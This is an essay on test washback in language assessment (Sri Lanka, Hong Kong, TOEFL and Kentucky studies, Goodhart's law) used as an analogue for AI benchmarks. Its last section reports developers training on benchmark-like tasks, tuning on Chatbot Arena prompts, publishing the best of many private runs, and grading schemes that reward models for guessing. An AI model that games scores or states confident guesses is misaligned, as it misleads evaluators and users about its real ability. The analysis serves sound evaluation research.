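# Test washback from language assessment as an analogue for AI benchmarks

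## What is washback, and does it exist?

Washback is the influence of a test on the teaching and learning that come before it. For example, a teacher might drop listening exercises because the final exam has no listening section, or a student might start reading English newspapers because the exam has a hard reading section. The term comes from language testing, the branch of applied linguistics concerned with exams such as the TOEFL, an English test for foreign university applicants. Brown's *The Washback Effect of Language Tests* quotes Samuel Messick, a theorist of educational measurement, who limited washback to cases where a test leads teachers and learners to "do things they would not otherwise do". Drilling that would have happened without the exam is therefore not washback, even if it looks exactly like exam preparation.

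Writers on general education mostly call the same thing "backwash". Bernard Spolsky, a historian of language testing, pointed out in 1994 that dictionaries define backwash as an unexpected and usually unwelcome side effect, so strictly the word should not cover exams that officials introduce to change the curriculum. In practice the word does cover them, and many of the best-known studies are about such exams. The complaint that tests narrow the curriculum is much older than the term. *Washback in language assessment* (Green, 2013) traces it back to at least 1889, and credits a 1989 textbook by Arthur Hughes, *Testing for Language Teachers*, with prompting researchers to investigate it.

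The stakes of a test are the consequences of its score for the person or organisation that takes it, such as a university place or a school's reputation. The construct is the ability that the test's makers want to measure. A student can sometimes raise their score without improving that ability much, for instance by getting used to the question format, and this is a large part of why people worry about washback.

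The nearest thing to an examination in artificial intelligence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. If customers, investors or rivals follow the scores, developers have much the same reason as a school to prepare for the test, and preparing could change what they train and research. This is an inference from one field to another, and it warrants some caution because people in language testing were sure of washback long before anyone had looked for it carefully.

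### Alderson and Wall's challenge

In 1993 the language-testing specialists J. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall published "Does Washback Exist?". They had found belief in washback almost everywhere in the literature, and some writers even wanted to judge a test's validity by how much it improved teaching. But hardly anyone had collected evidence. Brown reports that Yoshinori Watanabe later counted over 500 assertions about the effects of Japanese university entrance examinations and only 10 empirical studies.

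Most of the evidence that did exist was self-reported. Green describes the criticism that early researchers had relied on questionnaires and interviews with people who had a stake in the exam, and had little data on what happened in classrooms. These reports could mislead, because a teacher who dislikes an exam may blame it for lessons that would have been the same without it, and an official who introduced the exam has an incentive to think it is working.

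A later study in Israel, which Bailey (1999) describes in detail in *Washback in Language Testing*, gives some idea of the size of the problem. Elana Shohamy and two colleagues asked about a national exam in English as a foreign language that had recently acquired a new oral test. School inspectors called its washback on teaching tremendous. Teachers and students were less positive, and the students' own answers were hard to reconcile. Of the 50 who filled in the questionnaire, 68% thought the exam promoted learning to a large or very large degree, but only 34% reported a large effect on their own English, and 46% reported little or none.

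Alderson and Wall also thought that the belief was too vague to test, and they broke it into fifteen hypotheses. The first two are that a test will influence teaching (1) and learning (2). The next four are that it will influence what teachers teach (3), how they teach it (4), what learners learn (5) and how they learn it (6). Another four are that it will influence the rate and sequence of teaching (7) and learning (8), and the degree and depth of teaching (9) and learning (10). Hypothesis 11 is that it will influence attitudes to the content and method of teaching and learning. The next two are that tests with important consequences will have washback (12) and that tests without them will have none (13). The last two, which contradict each other, are that tests will have washback on all learners and teachers (14) and that they will have washback on only some (15).

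The hypotheses are separated this finely because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. A school could replace its textbook because of an exam, as hypothesis 3 predicts, while its teachers go on lecturing as before, which would count against hypothesis 4. An exam could also speed up a course while making it shallower.

### The evidence before 1993

Alderson and Wall had few studies to draw on, and the results were mixed. Thomas Kellaghan's experiment in Ireland found that introducing tests into schools had little effect, but nothing depended on the scores. The result is consistent with hypothesis 13, but it is a poor guide to what happens when university admission depends on an exam.

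Wesdorp investigated the fear that multiple-choice tests would damage language education in the Netherlands. Twelve years after multiple-choice writing tests were introduced, the quality of Dutch pupils' essays had not changed, and Wesdorp concluded that the complaints had no basis. This is decent evidence against a large loss of writing ability, but weaker evidence about washback itself. Teachers could have changed their lessons considerably without affecting pupils' essays, or other influences on writing could have cancelled out the effect.

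The most encouraging case came from Hughes, who in 1988 described a new English test at an English-medium university in Istanbul. The test set tasks like those students would face as first-year undergraduates. Its announcement dismayed the English teachers, many of whom were convinced that they could not prepare students for it, although preparing students for such tasks was supposedly already their job. Hughes measured the outcome with a separate, widely recognised exam, the Michigan Test. In earlier years, fewer than 50% of students had reached the minimum score for their own subject. At the end of the new test's first year, 72% reached the minimum for liberal arts and education, which was higher than the minimum for other disciplines, and after a summer school 83% had reached it.

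In 1999, Bailey knew of no other study of language-test washback that had documented gains in learning. The gain was measured on a separate exam, which makes it harder to attribute to practice with the new test's format. Its cause is still unclear, because the university introduced a new syllabus, new textbooks, teacher training and summer courses along with the test, and nobody recorded what changed in the classrooms. Hughes could reply that the test forced the university to make these changes, and that washback worked through them. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the figures whether the same reforms would have helped as much without the new test.

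In Khaniya's study in Nepal, the schools that reportedly did no coaching for the exam had the highest scores. This pattern could appear even if coaching helped everyone who received it, because a school with strong pupils has less need to coach them. It is also unclear whether these schools really did no coaching.

Mary Lee Smith, by contrast, observed American classrooms and found that classes dropped science and writing as a test approached. This was direct evidence for hypothesis 3, though it showed only what teachers stopped doing before one kind of test.

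### Watching the classrooms

Wall and Alderson did the same thing on a larger scale in Sri Lanka, where the authorities were introducing a new national English exam, the O-level, for pupils finishing their eleventh year of school. The English grade was among the most important of a pupil's school career. The authorities meant the exam to reinforce new textbooks and to push teachers towards communicative skills, which means using the language rather than reciting its rules. Over three years, Wall, Alderson and a team of local observers made six rounds of classroom visits in five parts of the country, some before the exam was introduced and some after. In the early rounds they also asked teachers what they expected of the exam. Most said they knew nothing about it, and the rest gave vague or confused answers. The lessons observed before the exam were therefore probably free of preparation for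 it, which made them a useful baseline.

The exam considerably affected the content of English lessons and how teachers wrote their own classroom tests. Teaching narrowed to what the exam tested, and according to Glover, teachers spent more lesson time on reading and writing. Wall reported little or no effect on teaching methods or on how teachers marked their pupils' work.

Sri Lanka's teachers seemed willing to go along with whatever the exam demanded, but many did not know what it was testing, and some had perhaps never received the official support documents. Many also did not understand the textbooks' approach or felt unable to teach in the recommended way. Hughes had suggested in 1993 that washback needs people who want to succeed on a test, believe that they know how, and believe that they have the resources. The teachers appear to have met only the first of these conditions. Where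 schools lacked books, pupils had to copy practice texts from the blackboard, and in poorer schools this sometimes took too long for them to do certain kinds of exam practice.

Evidence from Hong Kong was similar, and allowed a better comparison between what teachers said and what they did. In the mid-1990s, a revised school-leaving exam replaced reading aloud with role-play and group discussion. Of the teachers Liying Cheng surveyed, 84% said they would change their teaching methods as a result. She then observed lessons, including some by teachers who were preparing one class for the old exam and another for the new one. Reading aloud disappeared, discussions and oral presentations took up more time, and teachers used a wider range of techniques, but the patterns of interaction between teachers and students hardly changed. The survey alone would have led us to expect a much bigger change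 in method.

The study that did most to complicate the idea of washback was quite small. Alderson and Liz Hamp-Lyons observed two teachers at a language institute in the United States, each of whom taught both TOEFL preparation and ordinary English classes. They observed eight lessons of each kind in total. In Alderson (1998), an account written for teachers, the comparison looks like a classic case of washback when both teachers' lessons are pooled. The TOEFL classes had more test-taking, more teacher talk, more grammatical terminology, much less pair work and much less laughter.

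The researchers then looked at each teacher separately. The first gave far more tests in TOEFL classes than in ordinary ones, while the second never used class time for tests in either. The second teacher's TOEFL class had as much laughter as the first teacher's ordinary classes. Alderson and Hamp-Lyons concluded that the two teachers differed at least as much as the two kinds of class did. The institute also put up to 30 students in a TOEFL class, against 12 to 16 in an ordinary one, which could by itself account for some of the missing pair work. Nothing in the TOEFL required such large classes, though one could call the administrators' decision washback too. Asked what they liked most about teaching TOEFL, many teachers said they did not have to plan lessons or mark homework.

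Two teachers is a small sample, and Watanabe's similar conclusion in Japan also rests on two. He observed each of them teaching one course for university entrance exams that included grammar and translation questions and another for exams that did not. One leaned towards grammar and translation in both courses, while the other taught the two differently. Watanabe suggested that personal factors such as a teacher's education and beliefs may outweigh the exam. As he acknowledged, the comparison is flawed because he observed the first teacher six months before the exams and the second only a month or so before, when the pressure would have been greater. Still, both studies favour hypothesis 15 over hypothesis 14, and they suggest that a claim about how a test affects teaching needs evidence from more than one teacher.

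The Israeli research is the most informative on stakes, because Shohamy and her colleagues also followed a national test of Arabic on which little depended. When the test first appeared, teachers stopped covering new material and replaced textbooks with worksheets identical to the previous year's test. The preparation faded after they learned that the results had no immediate effect on them personally. By the time of the study, 86% of the 62 students who answered a questionnaire said that their class did nothing special to prepare, and more than a third did not know that the test existed. So hypothesis 13, that a test without important consequences has no washback, looks roughly right in the long run but wrong in the first year. It seems that people respond to what they believe the stakes are, and the teachers did not know the real stakes at first.

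Green concludes from two decades of such work that teachers tend to limit their lessons to what a test covers and to use tasks that resemble the test's, but that their methods are less obviously affected. Researchers have studied learners less, but learners too seem to decide for themselves how to prepare, rather than simply doing what the test or the teacher requires.

Much less is known about whether any of this preparation works. Green complains that researchers have neglected learning outcomes, and without them it is hard to show that preparation classes help. In his study of IELTS, another English test for university applicants, he found no substantial benefit from concentrating on the test instead of taking a broader course in academic English, although the teachers believed there was one. If that holds more widely, some washback consists of people giving up a good course for one that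 doesn't raise their scores.

### A new exam subject in Japan

Nearly all of this research concerns languages. *Impact of introducing "Informatics I" to the common university entrance examination* (Morihata, August 2026) extends it to computing. Its data cover a far longer period than those of the classroom studies, but they are again self-reports. In January 2025 Japan added a subject called Informatics I to the Common Test, the national examination that most applicants to its leading universities must take. Schools had taught compulsory informatics since 2003, and the government had revised the curriculum in 2013 and 2022, but the national examination had not included it. The study uses a questionnaire that the University of Tokyo has given to its first-year students every year from 2006 to 2026. Students report which of thirteen topics, from word processing to programming, they studied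 at school and which they "acquired".

A new curriculum and a new exam reached students together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Morihata had two ways to do so. The 2013 curriculum had come without a new exam, so its first graduates, who entered university in 2016, show the effect of a curriculum change alone. Some of those who entered in 2025 were gap-year students, who had left school at least a year earlier and so had followed the old curriculum but sat the new exam.

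The answers barely changed in 2016 but jumped in 2025. Fewer than 20% of the 2024 entrants said they had acquired programming, compared with about 55% of the 2025 entrants. Other computer-science topics also rose sharply, while most of the everyday skills that the exam was unlikely to test, such as typing, stayed roughly the same. On the computer-science topics, the gap-year students' rates of acquisition were much closer to those of their classmates on the new curriculum than to those of the 2024 entrants, which suggests that the exam caused the rise. This happened even though Informatics I counts for only 2% of the university's total entrance score, but applicants may not regard 2% as small when competition is this fierce.

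Morihata thinks the students' answers probably changed because their idea of what counts as having acquired a topic changed. Before 2025 they may have had professional programmers in mind, and afterwards they may have felt that solving the exam's questions was enough. Morihata does not believe that programming ability nearly tripled in a year, because the answers, taken literally, would make programming easier to acquire than touch typing or word processing. The answers about information ethics, which covers copyright and privacy, also support Morihata's explanation. More students reported studying it, but the share who said they had acquired it did not rise. Perhaps the topic had seemed like common sense until the exam required students to know what the law says.

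Gap-year students' memories of school also seem to have shifted. These students were more likely than the 2024 entrants to say they had studied computer-science topics, and less likely to say they had studied word processing or spreadsheets, although both groups had followed the same curriculum.

A change in the survey's wording may also explain part of the jump. In 2025 the organisers added keywords to the computer-science items, and a student who saw "conditional branching" and "iteration" next to "programming" might have felt more confident about ticking the box. The gap-year comparison doesn't rule this out, since those students read the new wording too. Morihata answers that gap-year students' responses also moved on word processing and spreadsheets, where the wording had stayed the same, but accepts that the two effects cannot be fully separated. The respondents also attend what is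 probably the most competitive university in the country, and are likely to have prepared harder than most. Morihata, who teaches informatics to first-year students, admits to a possible bias towards thinking that the reform did little for their ability, and recommends checking self-reports against another measure whenever a curriculum or an exam changes.

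## What makes washback good or bad, and how does it relate to Goodhart's law?

People usually call washback good when it pushes teaching in a direction they already favour so, as Green points out, arguments about whether washback is good or bad are arguments between theories of learning. Messick partly avoided this problem by tracing bad washback to two faults in tests, which we can look for without first agreeing on how to teach.

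### Messick's argument

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls the first fault construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as an English exam does if it has no speaking section. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam uses such difficult prose that weak readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy, as when the wording of the options gives away the answer or a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Messick thought every test has both faults to some degree.

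Each fault rewards a different kind of bad preparation. If an English exam has no speaking section, a teacher can raise scores by replacing conversation practice with more reading. If the wording of the questions gives away answers, an hour spent learning to spot the clues may raise a student's score more than an hour spent studying English. If a test had neither fault, students who didn't cheat could raise their scores only by improving the ability being tested.

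In *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, Messick (1996) applied this to the tests that school reformers were then recommending as "authentic" and "direct", such as essays in place of multiple-choice questions about writing. An authentic test leaves out little that matters, and a direct test adds little that is irrelevant. So if these tests improve teaching, it is because they have less of the two faults.

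Messick also argued that a change in teaching counts as washback only if evidence ties it to the test. Lessons may be bad despite a good exam because the teachers lack training, or good despite a poor exam because the school is doing other things well.

This is why Messick rejected "washback validity". In 1986 the language-testing specialist Keith Morrow had proposed judging a test first by how far it achieved its intended washback. Messick replied that washback depends on too many uncontrolled variables to show whether a test is valid, and advised test developers to "seek validity by design as a likely basis for washback". That means reducing the two faults first, which makes good washback more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

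Messick had long argued that any judgement of a test's validity should consider its consequences. But he counted a harm against validity only if it came from one of the faults. If a university turns away many applicants because a sound exam shows that they cannot write English, he would call that a problem of social policy.

Frederiksen and Collins (1989), in *A systems approach to educational testing*, come closer to Morrow. They argue that validity becomes a problem when schools adapt to the tests that matter, since a test may stop working once everyone prepares for it. They call a test "systemically valid" if it leads schools to change their teaching and students to change their learning in ways that develop the construct. They recommend assessing skills directly and teaching a test's users how it works. *Validating Assessment for Learning*, which later compared their approach with Messick's,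 observes that theirs makes teaching to the test a valid activity.

Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "valid". Frederiksen and Collins are right that nobody can establish a test's long-run accuracy just by inspecting its questions. But their definition makes it harder to describe a test that measures badly but helps people learn. In 1993, Alderson and Wall suggested that such tests might exist and that washback may be independent of a test's quality. Even a poor exam might get pupils to do their homework and teachers to prepare their lessons more thoroughly.

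### What determines its strength and direction

Green's 2007 model treats the strength and direction of washback separately. Washback is stronger if people see the test as important, and it also depends on how difficult they think the test is. Presumably they will not prepare much for a test they are sure to pass or have no hope of passing. The direction depends mainly on the test's design, particularly on overlap, Green's term for how far the test's demands match what the course should be teaching. Where overlap is high, preparing for the test is much the same as studying the subject. Green adds people's values, motivation and resources to explain why two teachers in the same school may respond differently.

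On this model, raising the stakes of a test makes its washback stronger but not better. An exam with poor overlap would do the most harm when the stakes are high. Green also warns that washback depends on how teachers and learners see the test, so an exam with broad content could still narrow lessons if teachers believed it was narrow.

It is hard to say how much each part of the model matters. Green cites a study by Qin Xie and Stephen Andrews, who found that learners' perceptions of a test's design and of its use both influenced how they said they prepared. Xie and Andrews could not tell which had more influence.

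### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, several central banks hoped to steer their economies by controlling the money supply. This required stable statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy, but those relationships broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore joked in passing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

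Later evidence fitted the joke quite well. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a comparison of several developed economies in which each country's targeted measure of money behaved differently from its other measures.

The best-known version of the law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's discussion of the growing audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one of her examples, about examination grades, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

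The American psychologist Donald Campbell had argued more broadly in 1976 that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. He thought that achievement tests might be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that when scores become the goal, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the education itself.

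Campbell's clearest example was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions from the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test.

The test developer E. F. Lindquist gave a similar warning in 1951, well before Goodhart and at a time when very little depended on most school tests. He wrote that continued use of a test would weaken its correlation with what it was meant to represent, because the tested behaviour would become the real objective of teaching (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*).

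Goodhart's law is about how informative a score remains. Washback is about what people do because of the test, and it can be good. Campbell covered both, but only the harmful cases. Harmful washback and misleading scores often occur together, as when a pupil practises only the tested skills, but either can occur alone. Suppose a school moves hours from science to mathematics because only mathematics has an exam. The mathematics scores may remain accurate while the pupils learn much less science, as in the American classrooms that dropped science before a test. Conversely, a teacher who secretly corrects pupils' answer sheets makes the scores worthless without changing what anyone taught or learned.

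### Kinds of test preparation

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified the ways in which teachers respond to pressure for higher scores. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder, or find more effective methods, and all of these should produce real learning, at least up to a point. They can also cheat, which produces none. The effects of reallocation and coaching are harder to judge. (The original list has a seventh kind, alignment with official standards, which Koretz's later account treats as part of reallocation.)

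Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the material the test emphasises. This can be an improvement if that material is more important than what it replaces. It inflates scores if teachers neglect something that also matters to the people who rely on the results. New York's eighth-grade algebra standards, for example, included working out the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, and understanding that arithmetic, algebra and graphs can all represent the same numerical information. The curriculum did not indicate that either was more important. Over four years, the state tested the first standard six times and never tested the second.

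Coaching focuses on details of the test that have little to do with the subject. New York asked 12 questions on one percentages standard over five years. Eleven of them gave a starting amount and a percentage, and asked for either the product or the new total. A teacher could train pupils to recognise the two types from words such as "total" and "new". Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of its five questions asked for the largest of four numbers. Pupils could usually answer by picking the largest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is. Test developers have an incentive to repeat question types because similar questions cost less to write and make scores easier to compare from year to year.

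Koretz and colleagues explain the difference by treating a test as a set of elements, which include both skills and incidental features such as question format. Each element has a test weight, which is how much it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion that people want to draw. If $\Delta p_i$ is the change in performance on element $i$, $w_i$ its test weight and $v_i$ its inference weight, then we can write:

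$$\text{score inflation} = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta p_i - \sum_i v_i\,\Delta p_i = \sum_i (w_i - v_i)\,\Delta p_i$$

Reallocation moves effort to skills with a high test weight. Pupils do improve at those skills, but it is a mistake to assume that they have improved as much at the rest. Coaching moves effort to features with an inference weight of zero, which can make even the result for a single skill misleading, as with the pupils who can compare exponents without understanding them.

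### A worked example

An invented example shows how far a test score can diverge from a learner's ability. Suppose the ability consists of two equally important skills, A and B. A learner starts at 40 on both, and each unit of effort adds 5 points to one of them. The learner has ten units of effort, or fourteen if the stakes are high. In the last row, the learner spends two units on test-taking tricks, and each of those units adds 5 points to the score but nothing to either skill.

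| Situation | Effort on A | Effort on B | Effort on tricks | Score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 5 | 0 | none | 65 |
| Test covers A only | 9 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 65 |
| Test covers A only, high stakes | 12 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Test covers both, high stakes | 7 | 7 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Test covers both, tricks work | 4 | 4 | 2 | 70 | 60 |

When the test covers only A and the stakes are low, the learner ends up with 85 on A and 45 on B. The score overstates the learner's ability by 20 points, but the average is still 65, as it would have been without a test. The average stays the same because we assume every unit of effort is worth 5 points. If returns diminished, putting nearly everything into A would lower it. Even with the same average, 85 and 45 are worse than 65 on both for anyone who needs both skills.

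High stakes make the same test a worse measure, because the score is now 25 points too high, but the learner's average is 10 points higher than without the test. Whether this is good washback depends on how much it matters that B has reached only 50, and on what the learner gave up to put in four more units of effort. If the high-stakes test covers both skills, the learner's average is the same and the score is accurate, so better overlap is clearly preferable here.

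The tricks inflate the score by only 10 points, the least of the three inflated cases, but this is the only case where the learner ends up worse off than with no test. So the amount of inflation is a poor guide to whether a test helped or harmed the people who prepared for it. An AI benchmark could in principle produce any of these outcomes.

### Checking against a second test

Nobody can observe the true average outside an invented example. Researchers usually substitute a second test of the same subject, with stakes low enough that nobody prepares for it. If pupils have really improved, most of the gain should appear on the second test too. In the United States, researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state.

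In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and sanctions for schools. The legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's frameworks, so the two tests should have differed fairly little in content, which made Kentucky an unusually good place to compare them. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, and not at all on NAEP. In mathematics, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that gains on NAEP were only about a quarter as large as those on the state test. It concluded that the state gains were substantially inflated.

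The Kentucky test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, the formats that reformers hoped would make teaching to the test worthwhile. Its scores were still inflated, which is fairly strong evidence that such formats do not prevent inflation by themselves.

Kentucky's pupils may still have made real progress later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the state's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. Some people doubted the rise because many pupils with disabilities had not taken the 1998 test. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't account for the earlier gap, but it counts against the idea that Kentucky's schools produced only inflated scores.

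High official stakes do not seem necessary for score inflation. In 1991, Koretz and three colleagues published the first empirical study of inflation, set in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced no formal sanctions. Four years after the district changed its tests, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that researchers have blamed the wrong thing, and that the cause of inflation is lax test security, whatever the stakes. Poor security does make it easier to teach the actual questions, but tighter security would not have stopped pupils in New York from practising the type of percentage question used there, because it was predictable.

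The most recent comparison covers far more of the country. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period from 2009 to 2024, excluding the change across the pandemic. This difference is a fifteenth of the early gap in Kentucky reading. Teaching to the test could explain the difference, but so could real progress on material that the state tests cover and NAEP does not.

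Their results also suggest caution about treating NAEP as the truth. About half of the variation in its two-year state trends is noise, because it tests only a sample of pupils. State tests cover nearly everyone, and in some cases an estimate based on state scores predicts NAEP's true trend better than NAEP's observed result does. Strathern's wording is too strong for state tests, which have been targets for years and still carry useful information.

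A second test can measure inflation, but it cannot by itself show whether the first test did any good. Green suggests that washback is positive if scores rise on both tests, and probably negative if they rise only on the one people prepared for. In the worked example, though, even the learner who had no test to prepare for would gain 25 points on a second test of both skills. To credit a test with an improvement, researchers also need to know how much similar learners would have improved without it.

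## Do benchmarks change what AI developers train and research?

### From the classroom to the laboratory

Hughes suggested in 1993 dividing washback into participants, processes and products. Participants are everyone whose work a test may affect. Processes are what they do that might contribute to learning, such as rewriting a syllabus, and products are what students learn and how well they learn it. On this view, a test first changes how people see their work, then what they do, and finally what students can do.

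AI researchers don't generally use Hughes's scheme, but it carries over fairly easily:

| Hughes's category | Language exam | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Teachers | Developers' staff |
| Participants | Students | Models |
| Participants | Textbook publishers | Companies that sell training tasks |
| Processes | Changing the curriculum | Changing the training mix |
| Products | What students can do | What models can do |

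The training mix is all the text and practice tasks that a developer uses to train a model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often automatic, rewards successful attempts.

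One weakness of the comparison is that a model has no motives about the test. A student may decide that an exam doesn't matter, or give up because it looks too hard, but the developer decides whether to prepare a model for a benchmark. Alderson and Wall's hypotheses about learners' choices therefore have no obvious counterpart in AI.

The comparison is also weak because outsiders cannot observe AI training as they can observe a classroom. Wall and Alderson could sit in on lessons in Sri Lanka, but the training data of most recent models is secret. Researchers have to rely mainly on developers' statements and models' scores, so their evidence is not much better than what language testing researchers had before 1993.

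### Changes to the training mix

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. Sutskever tried to explain why models did well on hard benchmarks yet made basic mistakes, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. He thought that developers inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals", meaning benchmarks and similar tests, when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, because they want a model to score well when they release it.

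Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint a month later, in a post that another site copied as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He wrote that teams at the labs inevitably build practice tasks close to the benchmarks. He explained that this is easy because a benchmark comes with a way to check the answers, which reinforcement learning needs. A teacher preparing pupils for an exam still has to plan lessons, whereas a developer can imitate a benchmark's tasks and use its scoring rule as the reward.

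Both men had left OpenAI in 2024, and Sutskever presents part of his account as hearsay. He also has an interest in the matter, since his company is betting on new research rather than on more of the current methods. Teachers in Hong Kong greatly overestimated how much an exam would change their methods, and insiders' impressions of AI training could be wrong in the same way.

Developers' technical reports are better evidence, because they describe what developers did to particular models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) collects examples from late 2023 onwards. The developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, added examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining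 mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive experiments comparing the benchmark scores that different mixes produced.

The Gemma and Llama 3 cases fit the definition of washback particularly well. With different benchmarks, the same experiments could have favoured a different mix of training data. Benchmarks could have this effect without anyone at Google or Meta intending to game them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all these practices training on the test task, which means training on material like a benchmark's tasks without using its actual questions. Contamination means that the questions themselves are in the training data. Nearly everyone considers it illegitimate, and careful developers look for it. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out work in many steps,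 against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copies and close paraphrases. The groups included Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A check like this can catch a reused question, but a new task of the same kind would presumably pass.

### What the preparation teaches

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much training on the test task matters. They tested 56 base models, which have only been pretrained, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). They used two benchmarks that were very influential at the time, MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

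The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. The researchers also reproduced the original difference by giving the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

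The newer models' higher MMLU scores seem to reflect skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the tester checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Tested this way, the newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

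In school testing, this is called coaching, because skill with the question format is not part of the knowledge MMLU is supposed to measure. Contamination is a less likely explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers to ARC should have had an advantage in both formats.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model some mathematics, just as extra lessons would teach a pupil. The older models caught up when given the same practice, but that doesn't show the practice was worthless. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating, and suggest that testers give every model the same practice before comparing them. That would make comparisons fairer, but it wouldn't show whether developers could have trained their models on something more useful.

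It is also unclear how far these results apply to the leading models of 2026. The researchers found similar patterns in 36 models trained to follow instructions or to chat, and on five further benchmarks. But they needed models they could train themselves, which excluded the most capable commercial ones.

Even a test without fixed questions can reward preparation. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, members of the public type whatever they like and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these prompts were partly predictable. In their sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

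They then fine-tuned three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using another AI model to compare each copy's answers with those of a rival model. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%.

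Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. I think the MMLU scores are weak evidence for this, since there is little reason to expect practice at conversation to help a model answer multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. A test on conversational prompts from another source would be a better check. The experiment shows that developers with Arena data could have gained a lot by training on it. Singh and colleagues think some probably did, but they did not observe it. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

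They did document a different way to raise a score. The Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about two standard errors above the true value on average. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Building a special version of a model for one benchmark is washback, but picking the best of several results is not, because it doesn't change what any model learns.

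Benchmarks may also encourage models to guess. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, instead of admitting that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being correct therefore scores $p$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

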